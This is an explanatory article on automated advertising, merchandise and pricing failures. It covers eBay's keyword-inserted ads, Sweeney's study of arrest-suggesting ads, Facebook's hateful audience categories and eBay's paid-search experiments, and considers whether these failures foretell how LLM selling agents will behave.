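# Automated advertising, merchandise and pricing failures, and what they foretell about AI agents

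## Automated selling and why its results go unchecked

Automated selling is the use of software to write advertisements, create product listings or set prices without a person approving each result. It spread with online search and marketplaces from the early 2000s. Most of its output is dull and harmless, but search ads for eBay have offered babies for sale, a T-shirt company listed "Keep Calm" shirts with slogans about rape, and two booksellers' pricing software raised the price of a biology book to $23.7 million. Since 2025, companies and researchers have given similar jobs to agents built on large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on text that write and reason in ordinary language. Whether the earlier failures are a guide to how these agents will behave depends on their causes, which lie partly in how selling software works and partly in the cost of checking its output.

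### How the selling works

On a marketplace such as Amazon, a seller can often attach an offer (a price, quantity and condition) to a product page that already exists. For a new product, the seller fills in a form with a name, description and pictures, and Amazon assigns an identification number once it has approved the page. Amazon tells beginners that offers from different sellers for the same product share one page, where one offer appears near the top, beside the button for buying. Amazon now calls this the Featured Offer, though most sellers and researchers still call it the Buy Box. Customers make most of their Amazon purchases through it, according to *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024), and a seller needs a competitive price to win it. A professional account costs $39.99 a month however many items it sells, plus a fee on each sale, and sellers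 can update thousands of listings at once from a spreadsheet.

Keyword advertising means paying a search engine to show an ad when someone searches for a chosen word or phrase. The advertiser picks the keywords, writes the ad and sets a bid, which is the most it will pay for one click. Google's *The ad auction* uses the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google's software collects every ad whose keywords match the phrase closely enough and discards the ineligible ones, such as ads aimed at another country. It then removes ads that fall below a minimum quality and ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank. The score combines the bid with the quality of the ad, the context of the search and several other factors, so a better ad can rank above one with a higher bid. Google runs a new auction for each search.

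An advertiser with a large catalogue will not want to write an ad for every product, so it can use dynamic keyword insertion, which puts the keyword that matched the search into a ready-made ad text. It can also supply negative keywords, words for which its ad must not appear. Because keyword insertion completes the ad only when someone searches, nobody at the advertiser reads that particular ad before the public does.

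Print on demand means making an item only after someone orders it. Printful, a company that prints for other sellers, says that the seller uploads a design and lists the product, a customer orders it, and Printful then makes, packs and ships it. The seller holds no stock and pays nothing up front. A shop can therefore display a picture of a shirt for years without anyone ever having printed it. Some services review designs before listing them. Amazon's Merch on Demand publishes a design only after reviewing and approving it, according to *Sell Your Designs with Merch on Demand*, a post by Jameson_Amazon on the company's seller forum.

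A repricer is software that changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to competitors' prices. Many repricers are just a handful of if-then rules. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, gives the example of a rule that keeps a price $1 below the rivals' prices. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built a simplified copy of a commercial repricing screen for an experiment, and a seller had very little to fill in:

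- a starting price
- what to do while holding the Buy Box
- what to do after losing it
- what to do if the answer would go above the highest permitted price or below the lowest

Even with only nine possible prices, those few settings produce 67,068 distinct strategies. The last setting is the lowest and highest prices the software may set. Amazon's *Automate pricing*, the page for its free repricer, tells sellers to set a minimum but says the maximum is optional. Sellers can instead rely on an automatic safeguard against prices far above recent ones. Price changes usually go through in under 15 minutes.

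An LLM agent is an LLM that is given tools and a goal and takes a series of actions by itself. In a shop, its tools may include the listing form, ad account and price field described above. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppliers of generative AI already publish blueprints for agents that connect to a merchant's catalogue, inventory, pricing and advertising systems. In those blueprints, the agent can prepare a price change and leave an operator to approve it. This is a form of human review, in which a person looks at a particular output or action before it takes effect. A repricer only changes prices, but an agent with the full set of tools can also decide that the problem is the advertising and change that instead.

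### What a check costs and who gains from it

All of these methods let sellers add another design, keyword or price change at almost no cost, but checking each one still takes a person's time. The writer Pete Ashton, quoted in Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM ... t-shirt*, pointed out that one more shirt design costs nothing to create, submit or host, so a design that never sells has cost effectively nothing. In an invented case, someone who spent five seconds checking each of 500,000 designs would need 694 hours, or about 17 working weeks. Sellers use the software largely to save that time. Amazon's page for its repricer quotes a satisfied customer who can now be "more hands off".

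So when is a look worth having? A check pays for its buyer only if

p × H > c

where p is the chance that a result is bad, H is the harm a bad result does to the buyer of the check, and c is what the check costs. (If the check misses some bad results, p should be the amount by which checking lowers the chance of harm.)

Factories have used a version of this for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule given by the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. Let p be the fraction of parts that are bad, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part, and k the cost of finding a replacement part. Inspecting everything costs k₁ + pk per part, and inspecting nothing costs p(k₂ + k). Both include pk, so full inspection is cheaper exactly when p is greater than k₁/k₂.

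Deming's own example was a television maker that tested every incoming circuit for $0.30, when a bad one cost $30 to fix later. Testing made sense only if more than one circuit in 100 was bad. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000, so the company was wasting nearly $18 on every set. Leaving things unchecked can therefore be correct rather than negligent. In a department store, by contrast, a check cost $0.25 and a missed mistake cost $500, so an error rate of one in 1,000 was enough to justify checking every transaction.

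Under Deming's rule, though, a company that stops inspecting must still sample often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. A seller who looks at none of the output has no estimate of p to use in the calculation and cannot tell when p changes.

The other weak point is H, because a seller working out whether a check is worthwhile will normally count only the harm the seller bears. Judge Learned Hand used nearly the same inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) to decide what care a barge owner owed. The barge *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker and sunk with her cargo of flour, while the man who should have been aboard was ashore without an excuse. Hand reasoned that an owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the injury, L. Unlike the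 seller's estimate, L includes the injury to everyone a drifting barge might hit.

An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose a company lists 100,000 shirt designs, of which one in 10,000 is vile. Each vile design does $5,000 of harm. The company bears $500 of that in refunds and lost business, and the rest falls on the people the shirt insults and the marketplace that handles the complaints. Having someone look at a design costs ten cents.

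| Invented figures, per design | Counting only the seller's harm | Counting everyone's harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the design is bad (H) | $500 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm if nobody checks (p × H) | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Cost of a check (c) | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Does the check pay? | No | Yes |

Checking the whole catalogue would cost the company $10,000 and save it $5,000, so it does not check. Ten vile designs go on sale, and other people bear $45,000 of harm. This happens without anyone being malicious or miscalculating. A commenter on the Boing Boing article gave a more mundane example, in which a flood of useless designs makes everyone else's products harder to find. Another commenter replied that this was real, "but not a cost to the t-shirt company".

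Checking can be worth the cost even for a selfish seller, because p varies from item to item. Suppose the company also has a blocklist, a list of words or items that software must not use or publish, and uses it to pick designs for a person to check. If it picks 1,000 designs, including nine of the ten vile ones, the expected harm to the company is $4.50 per selected design, while each check costs ten cents. An inexpensive way to choose which designs to check can prevent more harm than a large budget for checking.

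### Three degrees of automation

How the software chooses its next action determines what there is to check. Under **fixed rules**, the owner writes down in advance what to do in each situation, and the same input always gives the same output. Someone can read such a rule in a minute, but it is hard to foresee the inputs, which include whatever strangers type into a search box and whatever rivals charge. Hillenbrand and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe fixed rules as still vastly more common in online retail than complex AI tools.

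**Systems that learn from clicks or sales** are given a set of possible actions and a number to increase. A simple pricing learner keeps a weight for every price it may charge, tries prices out, and gives more weight to those that earned more. The number is often a proxy measure for what the owner wants. For example, an advertiser may want profitable customers while the software maximises clicks. Reading a learner's code reveals little about the prices it will charge next month. A learner may also need a lot of practice. In simulated markets run by Bichler and colleagues, learners that saw only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price.

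**LLM agents** are given their goal in words. Bichler and colleagues stress that such an agent has no built-in formula for success. It has a prompt, a record of the market and, in some set-ups, its own notes from earlier rounds, and it can choose a price based on a written guess about how a rival will respond. They also found that the same kind of agent priced very differently depending on how much market history it received and how often it had to decide. They concluded that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the underlying model will miss part of what determines the prices.

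Some systems are hard to categorize. In one part of their study, Hillenbrand and colleagues had LLMs fill in the repricing screen, and the resulting rules then ran unchanged for 50 rounds. That is a fixed-rule system, though an LLM wrote the rules. It seems most useful to classify a system by what chooses each action at the time it is taken, since that is where a surprise would come from.

### What "precursor" means

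In safety engineering, a precursor is an earlier, smaller event that shares a cause with a worse one. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, describes it as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. On launches before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals of the shuttle's boosters. Those flights returned safely, but on a cold enough day the same leak would have destroyed them. In Corcoran's rough equation, the accident equals the precursor plus whatever makes it worse, minus whatever had been holding it back. Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues (2010), in *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, also tie precursors to causes that engineers can already identify in a current anomaly.

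The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) deliberately defines a precursor broadly, as any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. It notes that the US nuclear regulator reserves the term for events above a set severity. A strict threshold can miss dangers that nobody anticipated, while a loose one overwhelms staff with false alarms. The report also warns about hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an accident that it had been obvious all along. Almost any mishap can start to look like a warning once people know of a worse event that came later, or merely imagine one.

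That is a real danger here, so whether the babies, the shirts and the book are precursors has to be shown case by case. Corcoran's examples mostly stay within one kind of machine, with the same shuttle seals, aircraft tyres or reactor valve involved each time. A script that prints slogans and an LLM agent that runs a shop have no parts in common, but they might share a failure pattern, meaning a cause of failure described generally enough that someone could look for it in a different system. The main difficulty is choosing how general that description should be. "Nobody was checking" fits nearly every accident and so predicts very little, while "there was a bad word on the list of verbs" is precise but can't recur in a system that has no list. Some causes may also have gone away. A script that joins words at random can't detect that a slogan is offensive, but an LLM usually can, so an offensive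 shirt from an LLM agent would need a different explanation even if it looked the same as the old one.

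## Ads assembled from words that people typed

Google's dynamic keyword insertion was working as designed when it produced the eBay ads for babies. Nobody at eBay or Google wrote the offending sentence, which resulted from how the parts of the ad combined.

### From template to finished ad

The advertiser writes an ad with a gap in it and marks the gap with a short piece of code, `{keyword:default text}`. A copy of Google's help text from the period, *How do I use keyword insertion?* (2010), uses the example of a dog breeder. The breeder's keywords are "poodles", "yorkies" and "west highland terriers", and the headline is "Buy {Keyword:Puppies}". The ad then comes together roughly like this:

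1. Someone types a search, and Google's software looks for a keyword that matches it. The match can be loose, so "poodles" may also respond to a longer search such as "toy poodles near me".
2. The software compares the search with the breeder's negative keywords. If the breeder has listed "free", someone who searches for "free poodles" will not see the ad.
3. If the ad wins a place in the auction, the software puts the keyword in the gap, and the headline becomes "Buy Poodles".
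4. If the keyword would make the headline too long, the software uses the default text instead. A headline could hold 25 characters in 2010. "Buy West Highland Terriers" has 26, so a person searching for that breed saw "Buy Puppies".

In this example, the default text appears only when the inserted word is too long, so it doesn't keep out a short word that ruins the sentence.

Google's keyword insertion feature puts the advertiser's own keyword into the ad, though some marketing blogs say that it inserts whatever the person searched for. Google's *About keyword insertion for your ad text* explains that this lets advertisers anticipate what their ads will show. It also prevents a stranger from typing abuse into Google and having it appear in an advertiser's headline. But this protection only works if the advertiser knows what is on the keyword list.

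In 2010, Google told advertisers to use the feature with care. All the keywords in a group should be closely related and fit every ad that used them. Better still, the breeder could make a separate group, with its own ad, for each breed.

### eBay's ads for things it did not sell

eBay did more or less the opposite. Its vice president of internet marketing, Matt Ackley, described the system at a retail conference, and SLI Systems, a company selling a similar service, wrote up the talk. eBay watched what people searched for on its own site and automatically bought those words as keywords on Google, Yahoo and MSN. About 100 people, most of them engineers, looked after a list that ran to millions of keywords. "Joe dimaggio cards" was on it, and so was "bodily fluids".

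eBay's system treated a search on the site as a reason to advertise and often inserted the search term into a generic text, so one person's search on eBay could become the headline of an ad that another person saw on Google. Search Engine Journal gives "Buy It Cheap On eBay" and "Shop on eBay and Save" as typical wording. But a search doesn't show that eBay has the item, and the person searching may want something related to the word rather than the thing itself.

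The results were a running joke for years. Search Engine Watch's *Poor Relevancy and Automated Search Ads* collected eBay ads for bastards, idiots, mothers, lost children and Nazis. The article also included ads for plutonium from Amazon and Shopping.com, and its writer noted that a colleague had covered the problem as early as 2002. In January 2006, the journalism institute Poynter (2006) shared an eBay ad for a "Journalism Sale" that had appeared beside a story about journalism.

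eBay was running the baby ad by 21 June 2006, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Funny Google AdWords & eBay Ad* (2006) printed the text shown for the search "baby": "Baby. Buy it Cheap on eBay. Low Prices, New and Used". The writer called this nothing new and said it was a slow news day. Nearly three years later, someone at the marketing firm Cardinal Path (2009) found eBay advertising babies again while researching adoption for a client. eBay's ads still used keyword insertion in 2012, according to Search Engine Land's *eBay's "Paid Search Is Ineffective" Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again*, which also recalls the line "Bid on Cancer now".

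The evidence for an ad offering slaves is weaker. Linkdex's *6 Critical PPC Lessons from eBay's Biggest AdWords Mistakes* mentions ads for slaves and wives, but it is a retrospective post on a marketing blog, not a dated report from the time.

One ad drew a serious complaint. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Allows the Sale of "Low Priced Women"* reported on 14 January 2005 that a forum member, probably in Britain, had searched for women and anger and seen "Women For Sale. Low Priced Women. Big Selection!" above a link to ebay.co.uk. The ad carried the tag "(aff)", which usually marked an affiliate, an outside marketer who earns a commission for sending buyers to a site. eBay may not have placed this ad itself.

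The member asked Google whether a search for "africans and anger" would have brought up Africans for sale, and whether Google had any way to forbid certain combinations of words. The member added that after an earlier complaint, the ad's wording had changed but its link had stayed. Google's automated reply had said that the ad must have appeared in the short time between its upload and its review by staff.

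A Google representative then apologised on the forum. According to Search Engine Watch's *Low Priced Women On eBay*, the representative conceded that a potentially offensive ad would occasionally run until someone could review it. A reviewer looking at 10,000, 50,000 or "maybe even 250,000 keywords" might also miss a few that became inappropriate once inserted into an ad. At five seconds each, just reading 250,000 keywords, without trying them in the ad, would take one reviewer about nine working weeks.

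### Why neither half looked wrong

"Low priced cameras. Big selection!" is an ordinary ad. "Women" is also an ordinary keyword for a site that sells women's shoes and clothes, which is how Search Engine Watch explained the bid. Someone who read only the template or only the keyword list would have approved it, because the problem appears only when the two are combined.

| Word in the gap | Finished ad | What the searcher probably wants |
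|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Low priced cameras. Big selection! | A camera |
| Women | Low priced women. Big selection! | Shoes, clothes or something to read |

The template makes sense only if the word in the gap names goods for sale, an assumption that nobody wrote down. A keyword only has to be something a possible customer might type. Most keywords from a shopping site happen to meet both conditions. "Baby" meets only the second, because people type it when they want a pram.

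A filter for rude words would have caught "bastards" but not "baby", "women" or "mothers". Negative keywords are a clumsy remedy too, because if eBay had made "women" a negative keyword, it would have lost the searches for women's shoes along with the bad ads. ClickThrough Marketing describes the same problem at Light in the Box, an online shop whose fashion ads were appearing on searches about gardening. The shop also sold gardening products, so it had to choose carefully which campaigns should have "gardening" as a negative keyword.

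A better fix is to replace broad keywords with narrow ones. The search marketer Larry Kim, in a post republished by Nexus Security as *Dear eBay, Your Ads Are Ineffective Because They're Not Great*, suggested "baby bottles" or "baby stroller" instead of "baby". Either phrase would have made sense in eBay's all-purpose text. But someone would have to go through millions of keywords to narrow them, and eBay had automated the list to avoid that work.

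It also had little reason to start, because the harm from a silly ad was small and fell mostly on other people, as in the invented T-shirt company's accounts. Ackley said the system worked very well, but eBay's own experiments on its search advertising later cast doubt on that.

### Ads that suggested an arrest

eBay's ads inserted the words people typed into a fixed template. An advertiser can also give Google several templates for the same search and let software learn which attracts the most clicks. Searches for two people's names can then bring up differently worded ads without anyone having decided that they should.

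In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney investigated ads that appeared when someone searched for a person's name. A search for her own name brought up an ad headlined "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells background reports. Its database had no arrest record under that name. Searches for Jill Foley, Jill Schneider and Jill James brought up the company's ads without the word "arrest", although its database had arrest records for all three names.

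To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people from the web. She used about 60 first names, nearly all taken from earlier research on names that parents give mostly to black or mostly to white babies. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with black-identifying names were black, and 96% of those with white-identifying names were white. In September and October 2012 she searched for every name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site where Google supplied the ads, clearing the browser's stored data each time.

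Instant Checkmate bought more of the resulting ads than any other company. Several competitors also sold criminal histories, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest" in its ads. Some of its ads on Google said "criminal" instead, and Sweeney counted those as suggesting an arrest too.

| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
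| reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on Reuters less than once in 1,000 tries, and a gap as large as Google's less than once in 100. The Reuters gap was wider among names that Sweeney had found by searching for a first name with a degree such as PhD or MBA (63% against 47%). The share varied a lot between first names. On Reuters it was 86% for DeShawn and 23% for Jill, but 81% for Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies. Some of these figures are based on few ads, including only 21 for DeShawn.

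The percentages cover only searches where an Instant Checkmate ad appeared. On google.com, the company's ads appeared for 366 of the 835 black-identifying names but only 66 of the 1,349 white-identifying ones. Some of this much larger gap may come from the method, since Sweeney ran most searches by hand and the rest with software. It therefore deserves less weight than the comparison on Reuters.

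The ads may have differed because Instant Checkmate supplied the arrest texts more often for black-identifying names, though its founders told Sweeney in a conference call that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. Sweeney also suggested that Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery might have favoured texts it had already loaded.

The other main explanation is that the software learned from clicks. As Sweeney describes it, Google's software showed texts more often if they drew more clicks, much as a simple pricing program repeats prices that earned more. This could turn a small difference in the public's behaviour into a large one in the ads. Suppose a neutral ad gets 2.5 clicks per 100 views for any name, while an arrest ad gets 3 for one group of names and 2 for another. Software that settles on whichever text gets more clicks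 will eventually show the arrest ad almost every time for the first group and almost never for the second.

Sweeney could not tell these explanations apart because she saw only the ads displayed, not the texts submitted or the clicks on them. The founders' account, if accurate, is evidence against deliberate selection by first name and makes learning from clicks more likely. It isn't conclusive, since last names also differ by race in the United States. In an MIT Technology Review article copied in the AI Incident Database (2013), Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling, and Google said that advertisers chose their own keywords. The pattern could have arisen even if both denials were true, because the software could have learned it from people's clicks.

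This kind of failure is harder to find than "Low Priced Women". A reviewer could object to any ad that hints at an arrest without evidence, and one of the names in the study belonged to a missing 11-year-old girl. But reviewing ads one at a time, however carefully, would not reveal that black-identifying names get such ads more often. Someone has to compare ads across hundreds of names to find that pattern.

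### Audiences made from profiles

When Facebook users typed an employer or a field of study into their profiles, the company's software could turn the entry into an audience category and offer it to advertisers. In September 2017 the investigative news organisation ProPublica followed up a tip and found a category called "Jew hater", with 2,274 people in it.

ProPublica tried to buy an ad for that group, but Facebook required a larger audience. Its software suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment", which covers the US constitutional right to bear arms. That would have brought the total to 119,000. The reporters instead added three other antisemitic or pro-Hitler phrases that came up as they typed. Facebook listed all three as fields of study, with 18 people in total. That was still not enough, so the reporters added the SS and the Nazi Party, which Facebook listed as employers,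 and finally people interested in a German far-right party.

The reporters spent $30 on three promoted posts, all of which Facebook approved within 15 minutes. The posts reached 5,897 people. Fewer than 2,300 people were in the categories with openly antisemitic or pro-Hitler phrases, so most of those reached must have come from the groups that ProPublica added to meet the minimum audience size. That minimum was the only obstacle the reporters met, and the software had offered to help them meet it.

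On its approval screen, Facebook replaced "Jew hater" with "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for antisemitism. Some part of the system had apparently linked the phrase to the right subject, so the failure may not have been simply one of recognition. The sale still went ahead because nobody had set up the system to use that information to block it.

Facebook removed the categories after ProPublica contacted it. *Facebook Tweaks Ad Targeting Process in Light of Anti-Semitic Category Controversy* (Vanian, 2017) reported the next day that the company had then stopped all targeting by self-reported profile fields. Facebook also pointed out that very few people had been in these categories, but its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, took responsibility in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook Looks to Curtail Ads Targeting Users Interested in Anti-Semitic Topics*: "we did not find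 it ourselves -- and that is also on us".

*Self-Reported Targeting* (Dunn, 2017), a notice to Facebook's developers, said that the company had removed more than 3 million terms and was restoring about 5,000 of the most common ones, such as "nurse" and "student", after people had checked them. Restoring only common terms made the checking easy and still gave advertisers back many of the terms they actually used. Facebook also promised that people would review new targeting options before advertisers could see them.

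Despite that promise, The Intercept was able to buy Facebook ads in 2018 aimed at people interested in "white genocide conspiracy theory", days after a gunman killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"* puts the group at 168,000 people. Facebook deleted the category and apologised. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Allowed Advertisers to Target 'White Genocide' Enthusiasts* quotes a Facebook spokesman as saying that people ultimately approved any newly added interest. If so, either a person had approved this one or it predated the new rule.

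A few months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019) reported that although Facebook had blocked obvious terms such as "Nazi" and "Hitler", the newspaper could still target ads at people the system classified as interested in Joseph Goebbels, Heinrich Himmler or the concentration camp doctor Josef Mengele. Its ads reached 4,153 users in 24 hours for $25. The audience classified as interested in Mengele grew from 117,150 to 127,010 while the reporters were working on the story.

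Facebook said its software had generated these audiences from users' activity, such as liking ads or joining groups, whereas ProPublica's had come from profile fields. The 2017 repair cleared out those fields but didn't affect the activity-based audiences, so the software kept producing bad categories.

Facebook also told the newspaper that the team that reviewed ad content was separate from the people who should have removed the audiences. The test ads contained only the word "test" or the newspaper's logo, so the content team had no reason to object. The problem was in the audiences, so, as with eBay's template, checking only one part of the ad missed it.

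Human reviewers face ambiguity here too. When the reporters chose a neo-Nazi band, Facebook's software suggested several related audiences, including "NPD Group", the name of an American market research firm. NPD is also the abbreviation of a German far-right party. Facebook investigated, concluded that the users were interested in the research firm, and kept the category.

### Suggested keywords, then and now

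*Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases*, which BuzzFeed News published the day after ProPublica's report, describes a test of Google's advertising tool. A reporter entered an antisemitic question as a possible keyword, and the tool suggested 77 more, many of them also antisemitic. A phrase about white people produced 14 suggestions, including racist claims about black people. The tool drew its suggestions from the text of the page the ad linked to and from what people were searching for.

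BuzzFeed News bought ads on a selection of these phrases, and they appeared 17 times before Google disabled nearly all of the keywords. Google said that ads had not run against the vast majority of them. Its software refused three phrases that reporters had found on Facebook, so Google did have a filter, but it let other offensive phrases through. Fortune's *Google Moves to Block Ads That Target Racist Searches* (2017) reported Google's statement that it had disabled a "majority" of the offensive keywords.

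Facebook sold audiences from a catalogue, so it could empty the catalogue and restore only the entries that people had checked. Google could not do the same, because its advertisers may type in any phrase they expect someone to search for, and there is no complete list to review. Google could review its suggestions, though, since its own software produces them and it decides which to display.

Even so, the problem had come back by July 2020, when The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology, entered "Black girls" into Google's Keyword Planner and got 435 suggested terms. Google's own filter had marked 203 of them as "adult ideas", according to The Independent's *Google made pornographic suggestions for ads targeted at women of colour*. Entering "white girls" produced no such terms. Google said that its filters had not worked as intended. Years earlier, Google had fixed its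 ordinary search results for "Black girls", which had been largely pornographic, but it had not made the same repair in Keyword Planner. As with Facebook's Polish label, one part of the software had classified the words correctly and another part displayed them anyway.

Keyword insertion has changed little. Google's current help page explains it much as the 2010 text did, though its example is now a chocolate shop instead of a dog breeder. The software has gained a few checks. Google says in its set-up instructions that the software can correct misspelled keywords or use the default text instead, and that it will not insert trademarks restricted under Google's policy. The same instructions list "nonsense" as a common problem but offer no automatic fix. Google only tells advertisers that inserted keywords must make sense in context.

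Search Engine Land's *How to use keyword insertion for more effective Google Ads*, a recent guide, warns that keyword insertion will put a competitor's name into an ad if that name is among the keywords. It adds that the feature now works only in responsive search ads. For these, an advertiser supplies several headlines and descriptions, and Google's software chooses which to show together. This leaves more combinations to check, since ten headlines shown three at a time make 120 different sets, even before any keywords are inserted. Google also offers Dynamic Search Ads, which do not use keyword targeting, so the advertiser has no keyword list to inspect.

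Google also recommends new keywords to advertisers. An advertiser who accepts a batch of them may then run ads for which Google's software proposed the word, matched it to a search and inserted it into the text. Google's help page still says that advertisers who accept the recommendations "must ensure" that their ads comply with policy after the keywords are inserted.

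## Automated bidding guided by a misleading measure of success

eBay's automated advertising had a more expensive fault than the ad for babies, and outsiders could not see it. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports that eBay managed over 100 million keywords with algorithms that it updated daily and that fed straight into the search engines' advertising systems. By the industry's usual measure, the ads earned back their cost many times over, but eBay's sales hardly changed when it switched them off as an experiment.

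### How a click gets the credit

A bidding program needs an estimate of what a click is worth before it can decide how much to pay for it. It usually gets this estimate from a record of which clicks came before a sale. Google's *About attribution models* defines last-click attribution as giving all the credit for a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked and the keyword behind it. eBay credited its Google ads with everything a person bought within 24 hours of clicking one. A simple program divides the total profit on a keyword's credited sales by the number of clicks, and pays no more than the result for the next click.

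In a hypothetical example, a lamp shop makes $20 on each sale before advertising costs. It advertises on two search keywords, its own name and "reading lamp". Each keyword brings 200 clicks at 50 cents per click.

| Invented figures | Shop's own name | "Reading lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ads | $100 | $100 |
| Sales credited to the ads | 40 | 10 |
| Buyers who would have come anyway | 38 | 2 |
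| Sales the ads caused | 2 | 8 |
| Value of a click, by credited sales | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Value of a click, by caused sales | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Return, by credited sales | 700% | 100% |
| Return, by caused sales | −60% | 60% |

Most people who search for a shop by name already intend to visit its site, and they click the ad because it is at the top of the page. The program would pay up to $4 for a click that is worth 20 cents. If it moves money from the profitable ad on searches for "reading lamp" to the unprofitable ad on searches for the shop's name, the reported return goes up.

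TikTok researchers Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, express the error as the share of credited results that the ads did not cause:

C = 1 − (results the ads caused ÷ results credited to them)

C is 95% for the shop's name and 20% for "reading lamp", but the shop's records show only the credited sales. To find out how many of those sales the ads caused, the shop has to see what similar customers do without the ads.

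Google left out that step in its 2013 advice to advertisers, which Blake and colleagues quote. It told them to subtract the cost of the ads from the revenue from sales made through the ads, then divide the result by that cost.

### What happened when eBay stopped advertising

eBay began with searches that contained its own name, such as "ebay shoes", where the error was likely to be largest. In March 2012 it stopped buying ads on these searches from Yahoo and MSN but kept buying them from Google as a comparison. People who no longer saw the ad clicked the unpaid link to eBay instead. After allowing for the time of year, Blake and colleagues estimated that eBay lost 0.5% of its clicks from MSN.

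They describe this as unpaid results recovering 99.5% of the lost clicks, but the remaining 0.5% is a share of all clicks, paid and unpaid. As a share of paid clicks alone, the loss was about 1.5%. The 0.5% estimate also has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true loss could have been somewhat larger.

Two more tests supported the same conclusion. When eBay dropped the ads from Google in July 2012, its clicks from Google fell by 3%, though this time it had no comparison group to correct for seasonal changes. In January 2013 it switched the ads off in eight of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable effect on revenue.

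Someone who types "used gibson les paul", hoping to buy a guitar, may not have eBay in mind, unlike someone who searches for eBay by name. To test ads on keywords that didn't include its name, eBay used a Google feature that let it stop ads in selected regions. The researchers picked 133 of the 210 US media markets at random, divided them into two groups with similar sales histories, and tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads. For 60 days, eBay ran no ads on these keywords in 68 markets, which had about 30% of its US traffic.

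Sales credited to Google ads in those markets fell by more than 72%. (They did not reach zero because neither Google nor eBay could always tell where a customer was.) Total sales barely changed. The researchers estimated that the ads had been adding 0.66% to sales, too little to distinguish from zero.

eBay kept its actual revenue and spending figures confidential, so Blake and colleagues calculated the return from public ones: $2,881 million of US revenue and $51 million a year of spending on search ads. On those figures, the ads brought in about $19 million, or 37 cents for every dollar spent. The researchers compared this with the return that standard methods would have produced.

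| Method | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression of revenue on ad spending | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% |
| The same, with controls for region and date | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% |
| Experiment | −63% | −124% to −3% |

(In their introduction, they describe the second figure as "over 1,400%".)

The simple regression is the furthest from the experimental result, yet it has the narrowest interval. More data of the same kind would have narrowed the interval further without correcting the error. eBay paid by the click, and people click more when they are already planning to buy. Spending and revenue therefore rise together even if the ads do nothing. Controls for region and date remove only part of this bias.

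The weakest input is the $51 million, which is a reported monthly figure multiplied by 12. But given the estimated effect on sales, the ads would have paid for themselves only if eBay had spent less than $19 million a year. A separate calculation in dollars instead of percentages gave a return of −80%.

The ads brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year, or who had not bought anything for more than a year. Among those who bought more than about three times a year, the effect was close to zero. Yet even people who made more than 50 purchases a year clicked a paid ad before 4% of those purchases. Frequent buyers accounted for most of the sales credited to the ads, so eBay was largely paying Google to send back its own regular customers.

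### Whether careless ads explain the result

Search marketers criticized the study. Larry Kim, in Search Engine Journal's *How Not to Run a PPC Campaign, Inspired by eBay's AdWords #Fail*, blamed eBay's careless ads, a lack of negative keywords and a list of 170 million keywords. The 170 million figure came from an early draft by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2013), who later changed it to over 100 million. Kim estimated that advertisers without negative keywords waste up to a third of their spending on worthless clicks. *Looking for a Good Response to eBay's Paid Search Opinions*, from the search agency Seer Interactive, pointed out that eBay was advertising used tissues. Search Engine Land objected to treating eBay's campaigns as typical of large brands, but not to the testing itself.

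The critics were right about the ads, and better ones might have won eBay more new customers. But last-click measurement would detect the waste when someone clicks on an ad for used tissues and buys nothing, because the click adds to the cost but not to credited sales. eBay's credited sales looked excellent, and poor ads don't explain why so few of those sales disappeared when the ads stopped.

Generic wording may have contributed by appealing mainly to people who already liked eBay. But it can't explain the result for "ebay shoes", where an ad for eBay was what the person wanted. Seer Interactive's writer also doubted that such a well-known company should have bid on so many searches for its own name. If poor wording were the main problem, the ads might also have worked better for products that suited the text, but Blake and colleagues found no consistent pattern across 378 product categories.

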